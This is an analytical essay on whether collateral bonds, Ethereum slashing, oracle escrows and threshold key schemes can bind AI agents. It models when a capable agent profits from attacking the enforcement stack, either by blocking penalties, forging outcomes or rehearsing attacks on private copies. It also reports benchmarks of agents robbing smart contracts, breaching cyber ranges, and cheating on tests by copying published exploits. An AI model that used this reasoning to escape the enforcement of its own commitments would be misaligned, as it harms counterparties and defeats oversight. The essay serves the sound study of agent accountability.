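# Trust assumptions in the computing stack beneath automated enforcement

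## How automated forfeiture works and what it runs on

In automated forfeiture, software rather than a court determines that someone has broken a commitment and takes the collateral they posted as a penalty. The collateral is called a bond, and breaking the commitment it secures is called defecting. Builders and people on bail have posted bonds for centuries, with judges and insurers to enforce them. Blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator, moved the arrangement into code. Researchers now propose it for AI agents, meaning programs that trade, hire and make contracts with little human supervision.

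*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) observes that shame, prison and fines have no real hold on an agent. Automated forfeiture is appealing because it relies instead on a bond that the agent has already handed over. But the threat to take the bond is only as reliable as the enforcement stack: the people, keys, software, networks, data sources and hardware that must all work for forfeiture to happen. A capable agent, one able to find and exploit flaws across many kinds of system, can attack the stack instead of keeping its promise, an option few human debtors have.

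In an escrow, a third party or a contract (a program stored on a blockchain that can hold and pay out funds) holds the collateral until stated conditions are met. In slashing, a blockchain's own rules take away a validator's stake on proof of an offence. A validator is a participant who puts up stake for the right to propose and vote on blocks, the batches of transactions that make up the ledger. A threshold scheme divides control of the collateral among n key holders so that any k of them, acting together, can move or seize it. These arrangements overlap in practice, and many escrow contracts are ultimately controlled by a threshold scheme.

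### One slashing from start to finish

Ethereum, the largest blockchain that runs contracts, has the best-documented slashing rules. Its validators each deposit at least 32 ETH, the network's currency. Time is divided into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch of about 6.4 minutes. Once per epoch, every validator signs a vote that names two checkpoints, the one it starts from and the one it wants to make final. A block is final once nobody can reverse it without making a large share of the deposited ETH liable to slashing.

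A validator commits an offence if it signs two votes in one epoch for different checkpoints, whatever the motive, because such votes could help two rival histories become final at once. *Beyond the Basics*, by the staking company Figment, explains that a surround vote, in which the span of one vote encloses the span of another, is also an offence. Enforcement depends on the signature scheme and the custody of the key. The signatures tie both votes to one key, but no rule can distinguish the key's owner from a thief, or from a backup server that the owner left running by mistake.

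Next, a computer has to detect the offence. Each vote looks valid by itself, so the computer must receive both votes, keep the first and compare them. Some clients (programs that implement the blockchain's rules; Ethereum has several independent ones) include an optional detector for this. One working detector anywhere is enough, which is a strength of the design, but both votes must reach that detector.

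The finder packages the two signed votes as evidence and sends them over Ethereum's peer-to-peer network, where other nodes check the signatures and pass the evidence on. Slashing begins only when a proposer, the validator whose turn it is to produce a block, includes the evidence in that block, according to *Part 2* of eth2book, an online handbook on Ethereum's design. Ethereum's *Electra* specification allows one item of vote evidence per block, though a single item can name every validator who signed both votes. The proposer earns 1/4,096 of the offender's stake for including it, or about 0.008 ETH for a 32 ETH validator. The reward is small, but including the evidence costs the proposer almost nothing.

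eth2book's *Part 3* explains that a validator stays liable until its stake becomes withdrawable, around 27 hours after it exits. Evidence that arrives later has no effect. Those 27 hours contain roughly 8,200 slots, each with a proposer drawn at random in proportion to stake. If proposers with just 1% of the stake hold the evidence and are willing to use it, the chance that none of them is drawn is on the order of 1 in 10<sup>36</sup>. Bribing proposers one by one to leave the evidence out therefore looks hopeless, unless a majority of stake refuses to build on honest blocks. A defector would do better to prevent any one detector from receiving both conflicting votes, or to exploit a bug that most proposers share.

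One measurement suggests that evidence does go missing. He and Li (2022), in *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, examined data from a public explorer of Ethereum's validator records and found that more than 75% of slashable misbehaviour had escaped the penalty. They left open whether this reflects a flaw in Ethereum's incentives or merely a bug, so the figure is weak evidence that the system itself is flawed. The data is also old and concerns ordinary validators rather than AI agents.

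Once the evidence is in a block, every client runs the same routine. It marks the validator as slashed, puts it in the exit queue, deducts the first penalty and credits the proposer. The slashing stands only if the clients agree on the result and the block stays in the chain until it is finalized. If the network settles on a different history, the slashing is discarded along with the block.

### What the offender loses

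The first penalty is 1/4,096 of the validator's effective balance, the part of its stake that counts for voting. It used to be 1/32, or up to 1 ETH, and eth2book still describes that older value. The protocol destroys the ETH it takes and issues the proposer's reward separately. The offender must then wait about 36 days (8,192 epochs) for whatever remains, according to *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade*, a guide by the staking company Chorus One. Figment estimates that the validator also loses around 0.05 ETH over that time for the votes it no longer casts.

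The heavier charge comes halfway through the wait, at about day 18. This is the correlation penalty, and it grows with the amount of other stake that the network slashed in the same period. Write B for the offender's effective balance, S for all the stake slashed in the 36 days up to that moment (so roughly 18 days either side of the offence) and T for all active stake. The penalty is then, apart from rounding,

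$$B \times \min\left(1, \frac{3S}{T}\right)$$

The share of stake lost is three times the share of all stake slashed, up to 100%. The multiplier of 3 dates from Bellatrix, a 2022 upgrade, and Ethereum's Electra code still uses it.

These rules remain in force. Electra's successor on the live network is Fusaka, which The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) dates to December 2025. None of the three features listed in Ethereum's *Fulu* specification, which covers the consensus half of Fusaka, concerns slashing. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, had no date for the main network at the end of November 2026.

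An Ethereum validator with 32 ETH staked that offends alone loses 0.008 ETH at once, about 0.05 ETH in missed votes, and a negligible correlation penalty, for a total of roughly 0.2% of its stake. If validators with 5% of all stake offend together, each loses a further 15% of its stake, or 4.8 ETH. If validators with one third of all stake offend together, each loses its entire stake. Ethereum's designers were worried about coordinated attacks on finality and set light penalties for solitary mistakes. The same mechanism could secure a promise made by a single AI agent, but it would need a different schedule of fines, because an agent that defected alone under Ethereum's schedule would lose very little.

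The code implies that a long exit queue can weaken the correlation penalty. The penalty falls due 4,096 epochs before the validator's withdrawal date, and S counts only the latest 8,192 epochs. Normally the offence is still within that window when the penalty is applied. But slashed validators leave through the same queue as everybody else, at no more than 256 ETH per epoch, so a long queue delays both the withdrawal and the penalty. For a validator with more than roughly 3.1 million ETH ahead of it, the penalty comes so late that S no longer includes the original offence. Taken literally, the code would therefore let validators at the back of the queue off lightly in a slashing much larger than that, which is the case the correlation penalty exists for.

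The draft rules in Ethereum's *Gloas* specification, part of the Glamsterdam upgrade, remove the cap on exits. The same arithmetic then leaves room for about 37% of all stake, provided the queue was empty beforehand. No slashing has come near this size, and people would very likely intervene manually if one did. The draft also stops the network from assigning slots to slashed validators. Currently, they can be assigned slots they aren't allowed to use, which leaves those slots empty just when the chain has evidence to process.

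### An escrow that pays on an oracle's report

Slashing needs no outside evidence, because two signatures prove the offence and any computer can check them. Most promises an AI agent might make can't be verified this way. Suppose an agent promises to keep a customer's sensors running for a month and deposits 10 ETH in an escrow contract. The contract pays the customer if it receives a report that the sensors failed for more than an hour. Otherwise, it returns the deposit to the agent at the end of the month.

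The contract can't read the sensors directly, so it depends on an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to the blockchain. The oracle reads the sensor log, signs a report and submits it as a transaction. The customer receives the 10 ETH only if the log is accurate, the oracle reads the right log, the right party controls the oracle's signing key, and a block includes the report before the month ends. The contract's code also has to do what both sides thought it did, and keep doing so if anyone holds a key that can change it. The customer probably monitors all this through an RPC node, a server that reports the blockchain's current state, and false data from that server could hide a problem until the deadline has passed.

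Better technology narrows some of these gaps. An oracle can run on hardware that supports remote attestation, a signed statement about which program the machine is running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that an oracle can guarantee that data came from a particular source but not that the source was right, so a well-run oracle can still deliver a falsified log. Xu treats verifying real-world work as an unsolved problem and adds that current oracles rely on human-operated feeds or trusted third parties, a poor fit where one automated system has to check another.

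Automated forfeiture also assumes that the report gets into a block. Ethereum's developers have planned a rule that would make it harder for block builders to leave out valid transactions, as the main feature of the upgrade after Glamsterdam. The Block reported that in November 2026 they were still debating whether to scale the rule back in favour of defences against quantum computers.

### Blocking a penalty and forging an outcome

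An attacker may try to block a forfeiture that is due or to forge an outcome. An agent that has defected can block its forfeiture by making the evidence, the report or the final transfer fail. A forged outcome either releases collateral the agent should have lost or takes collateral from somebody who kept their word. In the terms that Allen and colleagues use for trusted computers, blocking is an attack on availability and forging is an attack on integrity. A system can protect one of these properties very well and the other only moderately.

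A false slashing penalty on Ethereum is hard to forge because it requires two conflicting votes bearing the victim's signature. The attacker must steal the key, trick the victim's software into signing twice or break the signature scheme. Blocking a deserved penalty requires no forgery, since the evidence only has to be kept off the chain until the stake is withdrawn. In the sensor escrow, whoever controls the oracle's key can invent a failure and take an honest agent's deposit. Avoiding a deserved penalty is easier, because the contract returns the deposit if no report arrives, so a defecting agent only has to stop the oracle from reporting until the end of the month. If the contract instead gave the deposit to the customer unless the oracle confirmed good service, the agent would lose its deposit by blocking the report and would have to forge one to get the money back.

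In a threshold scheme with a fixed number of key holders, making a seizure harder to forge also makes it easier to block. If any k of n key holders can seize a bond, an attacker needs k of them to forge a seizure and n − k + 1 to block one. With three of five, both numbers are three. With five of seven, forging a seizure takes five corrupt or compromised holders, but three can still block a legitimate one. Designers who think mainly about theft tend to raise k, which can be the wrong choice for a bond because a bond is meant to be seizable.

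False penalties also weaken deterrence. A bond deters an agent from defecting because defecting makes the agent more likely to lose it, so an agent that expects to lose the bond anyway has less reason to behave. An attacker who can forge penalties can also extort payments or favours from agents that have done nothing wrong by threatening them with false penalties.

### What proposals for bonded agents take for granted

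Most published designs for agent economies take the underlying computing stack as given. In Xu's proposal, agents hire one another through contracts that hold the payment, check a cryptographic proof that the work is complete and release the funds. The parties need no trust in each other, "only trust in the contract's code and the blockchain's execution environment". That environment includes the clients, validators and networks described on the previous pages, and the hardware they run on. Xu also wants agents to post stake against the harm they may cause, though he recommends starting with liability for the human sponsor and moving to insurance and stake as the ecosystem matures. This order is sensible in that it keeps courts available as a fallback while the code is least tested, but it gives up that fallback later, when agents will presumably be better at attacking code.

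His safety measures include approval by several independent parties for large transactions and an emergency power to halt a dangerous agent's payments. Both are reasonable, but they add key holders whom an attacker can corrupt or impersonate.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) sets formal limits on what an agent can owe, but assumes that those limits are enforced. Agents are audited on how well they follow constraints, resist fabricated claims and adjust their behaviour under pressure. The weakest of the three scores fixes the agent's tier, and each tier has a budget ceiling. The first theorem states that the agent's exposure, defined as the sum of the penalties on its open contracts, cannot exceed that ceiling. Its proof takes as a premise that each tier enforces its ceiling, then shows that the weakest score determines which ceiling applies. The theorem therefore limits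 how much an agent may owe without showing that anyone can collect it. Baxi leaves enforcement to future work, listing forfeitable computing credits, public reputation and escrow as candidates, and says the theorems hold under "any enforcement mechanism that faithfully implements the tier-budget mapping".

This is a fair way to divide up a research problem, and Baxi states it openly. Against a capable agent, though, the argument depends mainly on the rules being enforced "faithfully." A second theorem holds that agents profit more from becoming robust than from becoming more capable. Its proof relies on capability having no effect on profit, because tiers depend on audit scores alone. That is true as long as the agent cannot touch the enforcement. If it can erase a penalty, or raise its own ceiling by breaking into the system that records tiers, then skill at finding software flaws directly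 increases profit and the inequality can reverse. The audits would not give much warning. None of the three tests an agent's ability to attack software, and Baxi's earlier measurements found almost no correlation between robustness scores and general capability. A top-tier certificate therefore gives very little information about whether its holder could break the mechanism meant to bind it.

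## How much a bond deters when its enforcement can be attacked

An agent that can attack the enforcement stack can keep its promise, defect and risk the penalty, or defect and also attack enforcement. Which option is most profitable depends on five quantities. G is the agent's gain from defecting, B is now the bond, and q is the probability that forfeiture works if no one attacks it. An attack on enforcement costs C and succeeds with probability a, in which case the agent keeps its bond.

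Count keeping the promise as zero. Defecting without an attack is then worth G − qB on average. If the agent also attacks, it pays C for certain and loses the bond only when the attack fails and forfeiture goes on to work, so that course is worth G − C − q(1 − a)B. For an agent that cares only about averages, the bond deters defection only if both figures are negative:

$$G < qB \quad \text{and} \quad G < C + q(1-a)B$$

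The penalty limit is qB, and the attack limit is C + q(1 − a)B. The attack limit is lower whenever C is less than qaB, that is, whenever the attack costs less than the penalty it saves on average.

If the bond is $10 million, q is 0.95 and an attack costs $200,000, a defector gains by attacking whenever the attack has a better than 2% chance of success.

| Chance that the attack succeeds (a) | Largest gain a $10M bond deters | Largest gain a $100M bond deters | Bond needed to deter a $5M gain |
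|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.5M | $95M | $5.3M |
| 0.5 | $4.95M | $47.7M | $10.1M |
| 0.9 | $1.15M | $9.7M | $50.5M |
| 0.99 | $0.295M | $1.15M | $505M |
| 1 | $0.2M | $0.2M | No bond is enough |

When the attack is certain to work, the bond deters nothing and only the cost of the attack, C, deters the agent. Even when the attack's probability of success, a, is 0.99, an extra dollar of bond adds less than a cent of deterrence, while an extra dollar of attack cost adds a full dollar. These numbers are illustrative, and the values of a and C for real agents have to be determined empirically.

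Designers often calculate only the penalty limit. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, sets an agent's stake at about 3.8 times the profit from defecting. The multiple accounts for a detection rate of 80.5% and a rule that takes only a third of a caught agent's stake. But the calculation assumes the agent can't change the detection rate. A nearly free attack that worked nine times out of ten would raise the required stake to about 38 times the profit.

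### Why a larger bond is a poor remedy

The idea that a large penalty can make up for weak enforcement has a respectable history. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people offend when the expected utility of doing so beats their alternatives. For someone with income Y who faces a fine f with probability p, that expected utility is

$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

An offender who is indifferent to risk weighs only the product of p and f, so the state can save money on police by lowering p and raising f to match. For such offenders, Becker found that the cheapest policy pushes p close to zero. In his model, p depends on what the state spends, but an agent that can attack its own enforcement can also spend money to lower p.

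*Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) extended the economics of enforcement to offenders who can pay to reduce their chance of being caught and fined. A bigger fine gives them more reason to spend on avoiding it, so the highest possible fine is no longer necessarily the best one.

The same thing happens to a bond if the agent can choose how much to spend on its attack. Suppose every $200,000 it spends halves the chance that enforcement survives. Against a $10 million bond, the best attack costs about $1 million, and the bond deters gains up to about $1.3 million. Doubling the bond to $20 million raises that limit to about $1.5 million. Each further doubling adds only another $200,000, because the agent responds by paying for one more halving.

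Larger bonds could even lead an agent to break more promises. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, showed that harsher punishment can increase crime when offenders can avoid being punished. Suppose an agent has made two promises, each backed by a $100,000 bond. It would gain $1 million by breaking one and $50,000 by breaking the other, and a single $200,000 attack is certain to disable enforcement of both. The agent breaks the $1 million promise, accepts the likely loss of that bond and keeps the $50,000 promise, because the attack would cost more than it gained. If both bonds are raised to $500,000, the attack becomes worthwhile just to save the bond on the $1 million promise, and with enforcement disabled, the agent breaks the $50,000 promise as well.

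The price of a bribe tends to rise with the penalty it avoids. In Polinsky and Shavell's model (*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, 2005), a corrupt official who catches an offender takes a fraction of the fine as a bribe to let the offender go. If that fraction is half, a $100 fine deters only as much as a $50 fine would, but doubling it to $200 restores the intended deterrent. A larger bond can therefore help against a key holder who knows how much is at stake and bargains accordingly. It doesn't help against a software flaw, which costs the same to exploit whether the contract holds $10 million or $100 million.

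Large bonds are also expensive when nobody attacks. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) tested bonds of different sizes in simulations of agents that cause accidental damage. Raising the bond from half of the payout cap to the full cap cut uncompensated harm from 6,260 units to 4,760. Larger bonds reduced it no further, because the cap limited compensation. From the smallest bond tested to the largest, the share of locked capital in use fell from 67% to 3%.

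### Agents with too little to lose

Even perfect enforcement can't take more than the bond. Economists call an injurer judgment-proof when he can't pay in full for the harm he causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such an injurer takes too little care and is too willing to do dangerous things. If he has $30,000, he treats a liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000. Under strict liability, where he pays whether or not he was careless, he takes no care at all if his assets are low enough.

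An AI agent may own nothing that a court can reach except its bond. If it gains $12 million by causing $100 million of damage, a $10 million bond won't deter it, however well the stack works. If it gains only $1 million from the same damage, the bond can deter it, but would cover only a tenth of the victims' losses. A good attack on enforcement reduces the agent's effective assets further. In the example with a at 0.99, a $10 million bond deters no more than a certain loss of $295,000.

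Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the judgment-proof injurer, who can't pay, from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches. Earlier writers had used the two terms interchangeably. The distinction matters for bonds because a larger bond helps deter an agent that has too little at stake but does much less to deter one that can stop the bond from being collected.

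Compulsory insurance looks more promising because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains, premiums priced to risk make the insured pay for expected losses in advance and spread the cost over time. An agent can't recover last year's premium by compromising an escrow contract this year. But the insurance has to be compulsory, because it is a bad purchase for anyone judgment-proof. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 in assets bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would not otherwise have borne.

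Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful their customers are and weaken them when insurers can't. To insure a bonded agent, an insurer would need to know how likely the agent is to attack the enforcement of its bond, which the audits Baxi proposes don't test. Minimum asset rules avoid the need to price this risk, but they can exclude parties who have little money and would have done no harm.

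### Other people's collateral as a prize

So far a successful attack has only saved the agent its own bond. Many escrow contracts hold collateral for a lot of users at once, and an attacker who can forge an outcome may be able to take all of it. Let L be the value of other people's collateral within reach, and assume that attacking the enforcement counts as a breach, so that the agent's own bond is at risk if it fails. The attack limit becomes

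$$G < C + q(1-a)B - aL$$

Suppose two agents each keep a $10 million bond in one contract and an attack has an even chance of success. The right-hand side is then −$50,000. Either agent would profit from attacking even if it had nothing to gain by breaking its promise.

Larger bonds can weaken deterrence here, because each agent's bond is part of what the others could take in a successful attack. With a hundred equal bonds in one contract, raising all of them has this effect once a, the chance that an attack succeeds, passes about 1%. An outsider has no bond to lose and attacks whenever aL, the chance of success times the size of the pool, exceeds the attack's cost, C. If the attack costs $200,000 and has a 1% chance of success, any pool above $20 million is worth attacking.

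Keeping bonds in separate contracts with separate keys reduces L only if the contracts don't share a flaw. An attacker who only blocks a forfeiture does not gain L.

*STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) makes a similar comparison for blockchains. It calls a blockchain safe if the least an attacker must lose (the cost-of-corruption) exceeds the most the attacker can gain (the profit-from-corruption). Without slashing, it argues, the cost can be almost nothing. A successful attack may destroy the value of the blockchain's currency, but that loss falls on honest and corrupt validators alike, so an individual validator has no reason to refuse even a small bribe. With slashing, an attacker who needs a third of all stake to break finality stands to lose that third.

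Deb and colleagues argue that this test shouldn't count all the assets on Ethereum as the attacker's prize, because honest validators check each block and reject one that awards the attacker other people's money. Those assets came to about $410 billion in June 2023, when $33 billion was staked, a third of which is $11 billion, so Ethereum would fail badly if they all counted. An attacker can still pay somebody, collect something outside the blockchain in return, such as dollars from an exchange, and then replace the history in which the payment happened. The prize is therefore limited to payments of this kind made while onlookers still can't tell which of two rival histories came first, and recipients can reduce it further by waiting out that period before handing anything over. Deb and colleagues also propose using slashed stake to compensate users who lose money, whereas Ethereum destroys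 it.

This answers the naive view well, but both sides of the comparison depend on the software working. If most validators ran a client with a flaw that made it accept a false block, an attacker could reach a much larger part of the $410 billion. The attacker loses a third of the stake only if slashing happens, which in the notation used here means q = 1 and a = 0. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) constructs an attack in which enough validators sign conflicting votes and keep the evidence off the chain until they have withdrawn their full stake. It concludes that slashing "cannot deter sophisticated attackers who can block their own punishment."

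### The attacker picks the layer

Engineers estimate the reliability of a chain of parts by multiplying. If an enforcement stack has six layers that each work 99.15% of the time, and their faults are independent, all six work together about 95% of the time, which is the q in the example. This is the right calculation for accidents. An attacker looks for the layer with the best return, so the attack limit is the lowest one that any layer offers:

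$$G < \min_i \left[\, C_i + q(1-a_i)B \,\right]$$

If engineers made five of the six layers perfect but left the last one unchanged and open to a $200,000 attack with a 90% chance of success, q would rise from 0.95 to 0.9915. That would be a real improvement against accidents, but the largest gain that the $10 million bond deters an attacker from pursuing would rise only from $1.15 million to $1.19 million.

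A layer that costs more to attack can be the greater concern. Against the same bond, a $1 million attack that works 95% of the time is a better choice for the attacker than a $200,000 attack that works half the time, because it reduces the expected penalty much more. If the bond were only $1 million, a $1 million attack wouldn't be worthwhile on either layer.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on their maintainers' total effort, the least effort (the weakest link), or the greatest effort (the best shot). An enforcement stack mixes these types. Detecting a double vote on Ethereum is close to a best-shot task, since one working detector is enough. The steps from detection to payment are more like a weakest-link system, because the evidence has to get through all of them.

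Varian shows that when each maintainer acts only in their own interest, the reliability of a weakest-link system depends on the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. If maintainers' costs differ, adding more makes the system less reliable, because the worst of a large group is usually worse than the worst of a small one. These results concern free riding among defenders and don't depend on anyone attacking.

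Varian then adds an attacker and compares each side's cost of effort with what it has at stake. If the defender's cost is lower relative to its stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker from trying again. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make every effort it can and the attacker keeps attacking. This is discouraging for bonds, because a small team that maintains one library or runs one oracle may earn very little from the contracts that rely on it, while an attacker who breaks the library or oracle can collect the agent's bond and perhaps the pool as well.

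### What if the agent doesn't know its chances?

An agent will rarely know a precisely, and Polinsky and Shavell point out that behaviour depends on perceived penalties and probabilities, not the true ones. Secrecy about defences might therefore deter an agent that could have beaten them. But uncertainty about a makes no difference to an agent that cares only about average outcomes. If it sees even odds that an attack is certain to work or certain to fail, it behaves as though a were 0.5, and the $10 million bond deters gains up to $4.95 million. A cautious agent would need a larger gain before it defected. An overconfident one will defect and lose its bond, which may compensate the victim but doesn't fulfil the promise.

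A more troubling case is an agent that attacks first and defects only if it sees that the attack has worked. If nobody notices or punishes a failed attempt, it costs the agent only C, so the plan is profitable whenever G is greater than C/a. At a = 0.5 this threshold is $400,000, compared with the ordinary attack limit of $4.95 million, and it doesn't depend on the size of the bond.

In the attack that *Too Late to Slash* describes, validators first find out whether enough others will join, and they sign something that could get them slashed only if enough will. Contracts whose code is public may let an agent test an attack in a similar way, by rehearsing it on a private copy. Punishing failed attempts is therefore more valuable than it looks, because it puts the agent's stake at risk during the test.

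### Future business

An agent with a good reputation stands to lose future business as well as its bond. If defection would certainly cost it business worth V, both limits rise by V. An agent that earns $100,000 a month and discounts the future at 1% a month has future business worth $10 million, as much as the bond in the example.

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) studies operators who post stake to guarantee that they ran an AI model correctly. Under a mechanism designed around repeated dealings, the required stake falls sharply once operators are patient enough. The threshold in the paper's stress test is a discount factor of about 0.932, which means operators must value a dollar in the next round at about 93.2 cents or more today. At that rate, all future rounds together are worth nearly 14 times the income from one. An agent that thinks it has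 a 10% chance of being replaced before the next round would value that dollar at 90 cents at most, which is below the threshold, unless it also cares about what its successor earns.

Reputation deters defection only if the agent keeps the same identity and others hear about the defection. An agent that can start again under a new name loses only what the new name costs. *AgentCity* suggests requiring a stake of 10% of a mission's value to register each identity, so that ten false identities would tie up the mission's full value. An attack that suppresses the evidence of a defection may protect the agent's reputation as well as its bond.

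Bonds and reputation also do not always reinforce each other. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models markets in which AI agents have reputations but no persistent identity. Locked collateral could have earned money elsewhere, so a larger stake makes honest work less profitable and can, under some conditions, increase the temptation to cheat. The model's assumptions keep this effect from outweighing the bond's deterrent effect. If collateral cost so much that it used up the fees from honest work, requiring more of it could weaken deterrence.

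For an established agent with regular customers, the prospect of losing future business may well deter misconduct more than the bond does. That prospect is a weak deterrent when misconduct would bring a single very large gain, or when the agent is near the end of its working life.

### Legal penalties for the attack itself

Breaking into an oracle is a crime in many places. If the law imposes a penalty F on an attacker with probability r, the attack limit rises by rF. In the example where a is 0.99, raising the limit from $295,000 to $5 million would take an expected penalty of $4.7 million. If the authorities trace one attack in ten, the penalty has to be about $47 million, and whoever owes it has to be able to pay. The judgment-proof problem that arose with the agent now arises with its owner.

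Penalties of this kind may also give the agent more to hide. *Controlling Avoidance* (Tabbach and Nussim, 2008) found that punishing avoidance after the fact can increase both avoidance and crime, because it raises the benefits of avoidance as well as its costs. Raising the cost of avoidance beforehand reduces both avoidance and crime. The paper suggests making third parties such as lawyers and accountants liable for helping offenders escape punishment, which works much like raising the price of that help. For AI agents, the counterpart would be liability for the companies that build and deploy them.

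European law is moving in that direction for builders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which makes producers strictly liable for defects in software and AI systems, including defects that arise from what a system learns after deployment. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 2026. If a claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the law presumes a defect. The European Commission withdrew its separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive.

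*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made such harm foreseeable to deployers. A responsible director therefore couldn't approve an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow somebody to revoke it. These controls can raise C before any attack begins, the approach Tabbach and Nussim favour. But they depend on someone being answerable for the agent, and *Law at the Speed of AI* also describes a gap in attributing liability when an agent causes harm. A deployer who expects to avoid liability has much less reason to pay for the controls.

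## What AI agents can do against enforcement infrastructure

The best evidence on the cost of an attack on enforcement (C) and its probability of success (a) comes from related tasks, such as stealing from contracts and breaking into company networks. This evidence gives only rough values for a bonded agent, which may want to stop a payment rather than steal.

### Stealing from contracts

In a study that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. They gave AI agents an hour to rob a simulated copy of each. The agents had the source code, standard programming tools and a large balance of simulated currency. An attempt succeeded if the agent finished at least 0.1 ETH richer (or 0.1 BNB, on a blockchain that uses that currency). Ten models, with eight tries at each contract, together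 robbed 207 of the 405, or 51%, for a simulated $550 million.

The models' training data might have included accounts of some of these thefts, so the researchers separately tested the models on 34 contracts that thieves robbed after that data ended. In simulation, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between them exploited 19 of these contracts, taking up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 did best, exploiting 13 of the 20 contracts robbed after its own training data ended. Simulated takings doubled roughly every 1.3 months over the year, but two contracts supplied 92% of the value, so that growth rate rests on very few cases.

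Somebody had already exploited a flaw in each of those contracts. The researchers also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 once each on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. One was a calculator function that credited the caller with extra tokens every time it ran, and the other let anyone claim fees that had no named recipient. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $218.

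That is a poor return for a thief, but a bonded agent has more at stake. If it has $10 million in escrow and enforcement works 95% of the time, a success rate of 2 in 2,849 saves it about $6,700 in expected penalties at a cost of $1.22. This estimate overstates the danger to a well-run escrow, because a contract that holds $10 million has probably had more scrutiny than a small token launched a few months earlier, and the agent needs a flaw in that particular contract. An agent that can choose where to post its bond has better odds, because it can first search many escrow contracts for one it knows how to break.

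The scoring would also have given no credit for an exploit that only blocked a payout, though such an exploit could let a defector keep its bond.

The amount an exploit yielded depended mainly on how much the contract held and had almost no correlation with the complexity of the code, so a large pool of collateral is an attractive target even if its contract is simple. On one benchmark contract, Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, compared with GPT-5's $1.12 million, because it also attacked the other contracts that shared the flaw. An attacker could do the same to bonds kept in separate copies of one escrow contract.

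Agents have more trouble with price manipulation. In a typical case, the attacker distorts the price that a lending contract reads, often by trading with a very large short-term loan, and then borrows against the overvalued collateral. In 2026, the venture capital firm a16z crypto tested GPT-5.4 on twenty such cases from Ethereum's history and counted any profit above $100 as a success (*Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*).

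The agent succeeded in 10 of the 20 attacks. The testers then found that it had looked up the real attack in a public record of transactions and copied it. When they cut off its access to anything later than the starting block, it succeeded in 2. They then gave it written guidance based on the same 20 attacks, and it still succeeded in only 14.

This kind of cheating is common enough to cast doubt on any success rate that nobody has checked against the logs. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught GPT-5.4 cheating in 14.1% of its cyber test runs and four other models in 7.8% to 12.6%. Copying an old exploit is cheating only in a test, and a real attacker is free to do it, so the higher success rate is the better guide to a contract that repeats a published mistake. For a new contract, the lower success rate is the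 better guide.

GPT-5.4 identified the underlying flaw in every case, including those where its exploit failed. In one failure, it missed the option of using two cooperating contracts to borrow repeatedly against each other. In another, it had the right plan but underestimated the profit and stopped. Lowering the required profit from $10,000 to $100 made it persist longer and succeed more often. An agent that defects only to block a payment may not need a profitable trade, so the 10% rate could understate what it can do, though the test doesn't settle this. Much stronger models have also appeared since.

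### Breaking into networks

Many key holders, oracle operators and staking companies run ordinary office networks, and an attacker who controls the network may be able to reach the signing keys or the machines that use them. AISI measures how well AI models can attack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model did better a few weeks later and also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower".

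Both ranges had planted weaknesses and no defenders. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted route in. The agent started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research systems' administrator. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run.

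| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 completed AISI's cyber range in all twelve attempts, and that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

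The bond examples above assumed that an attack costs $200,000. If it cost only $168, an agent with a $10 million bond, under enforcement that works 95% of the time, would gain from attacking at any success rate above about 1 in 57,000. Other factors, such as the preparation required and the risk of punishment, may still deter an attack, but the cost of computing alone no longer deters much.

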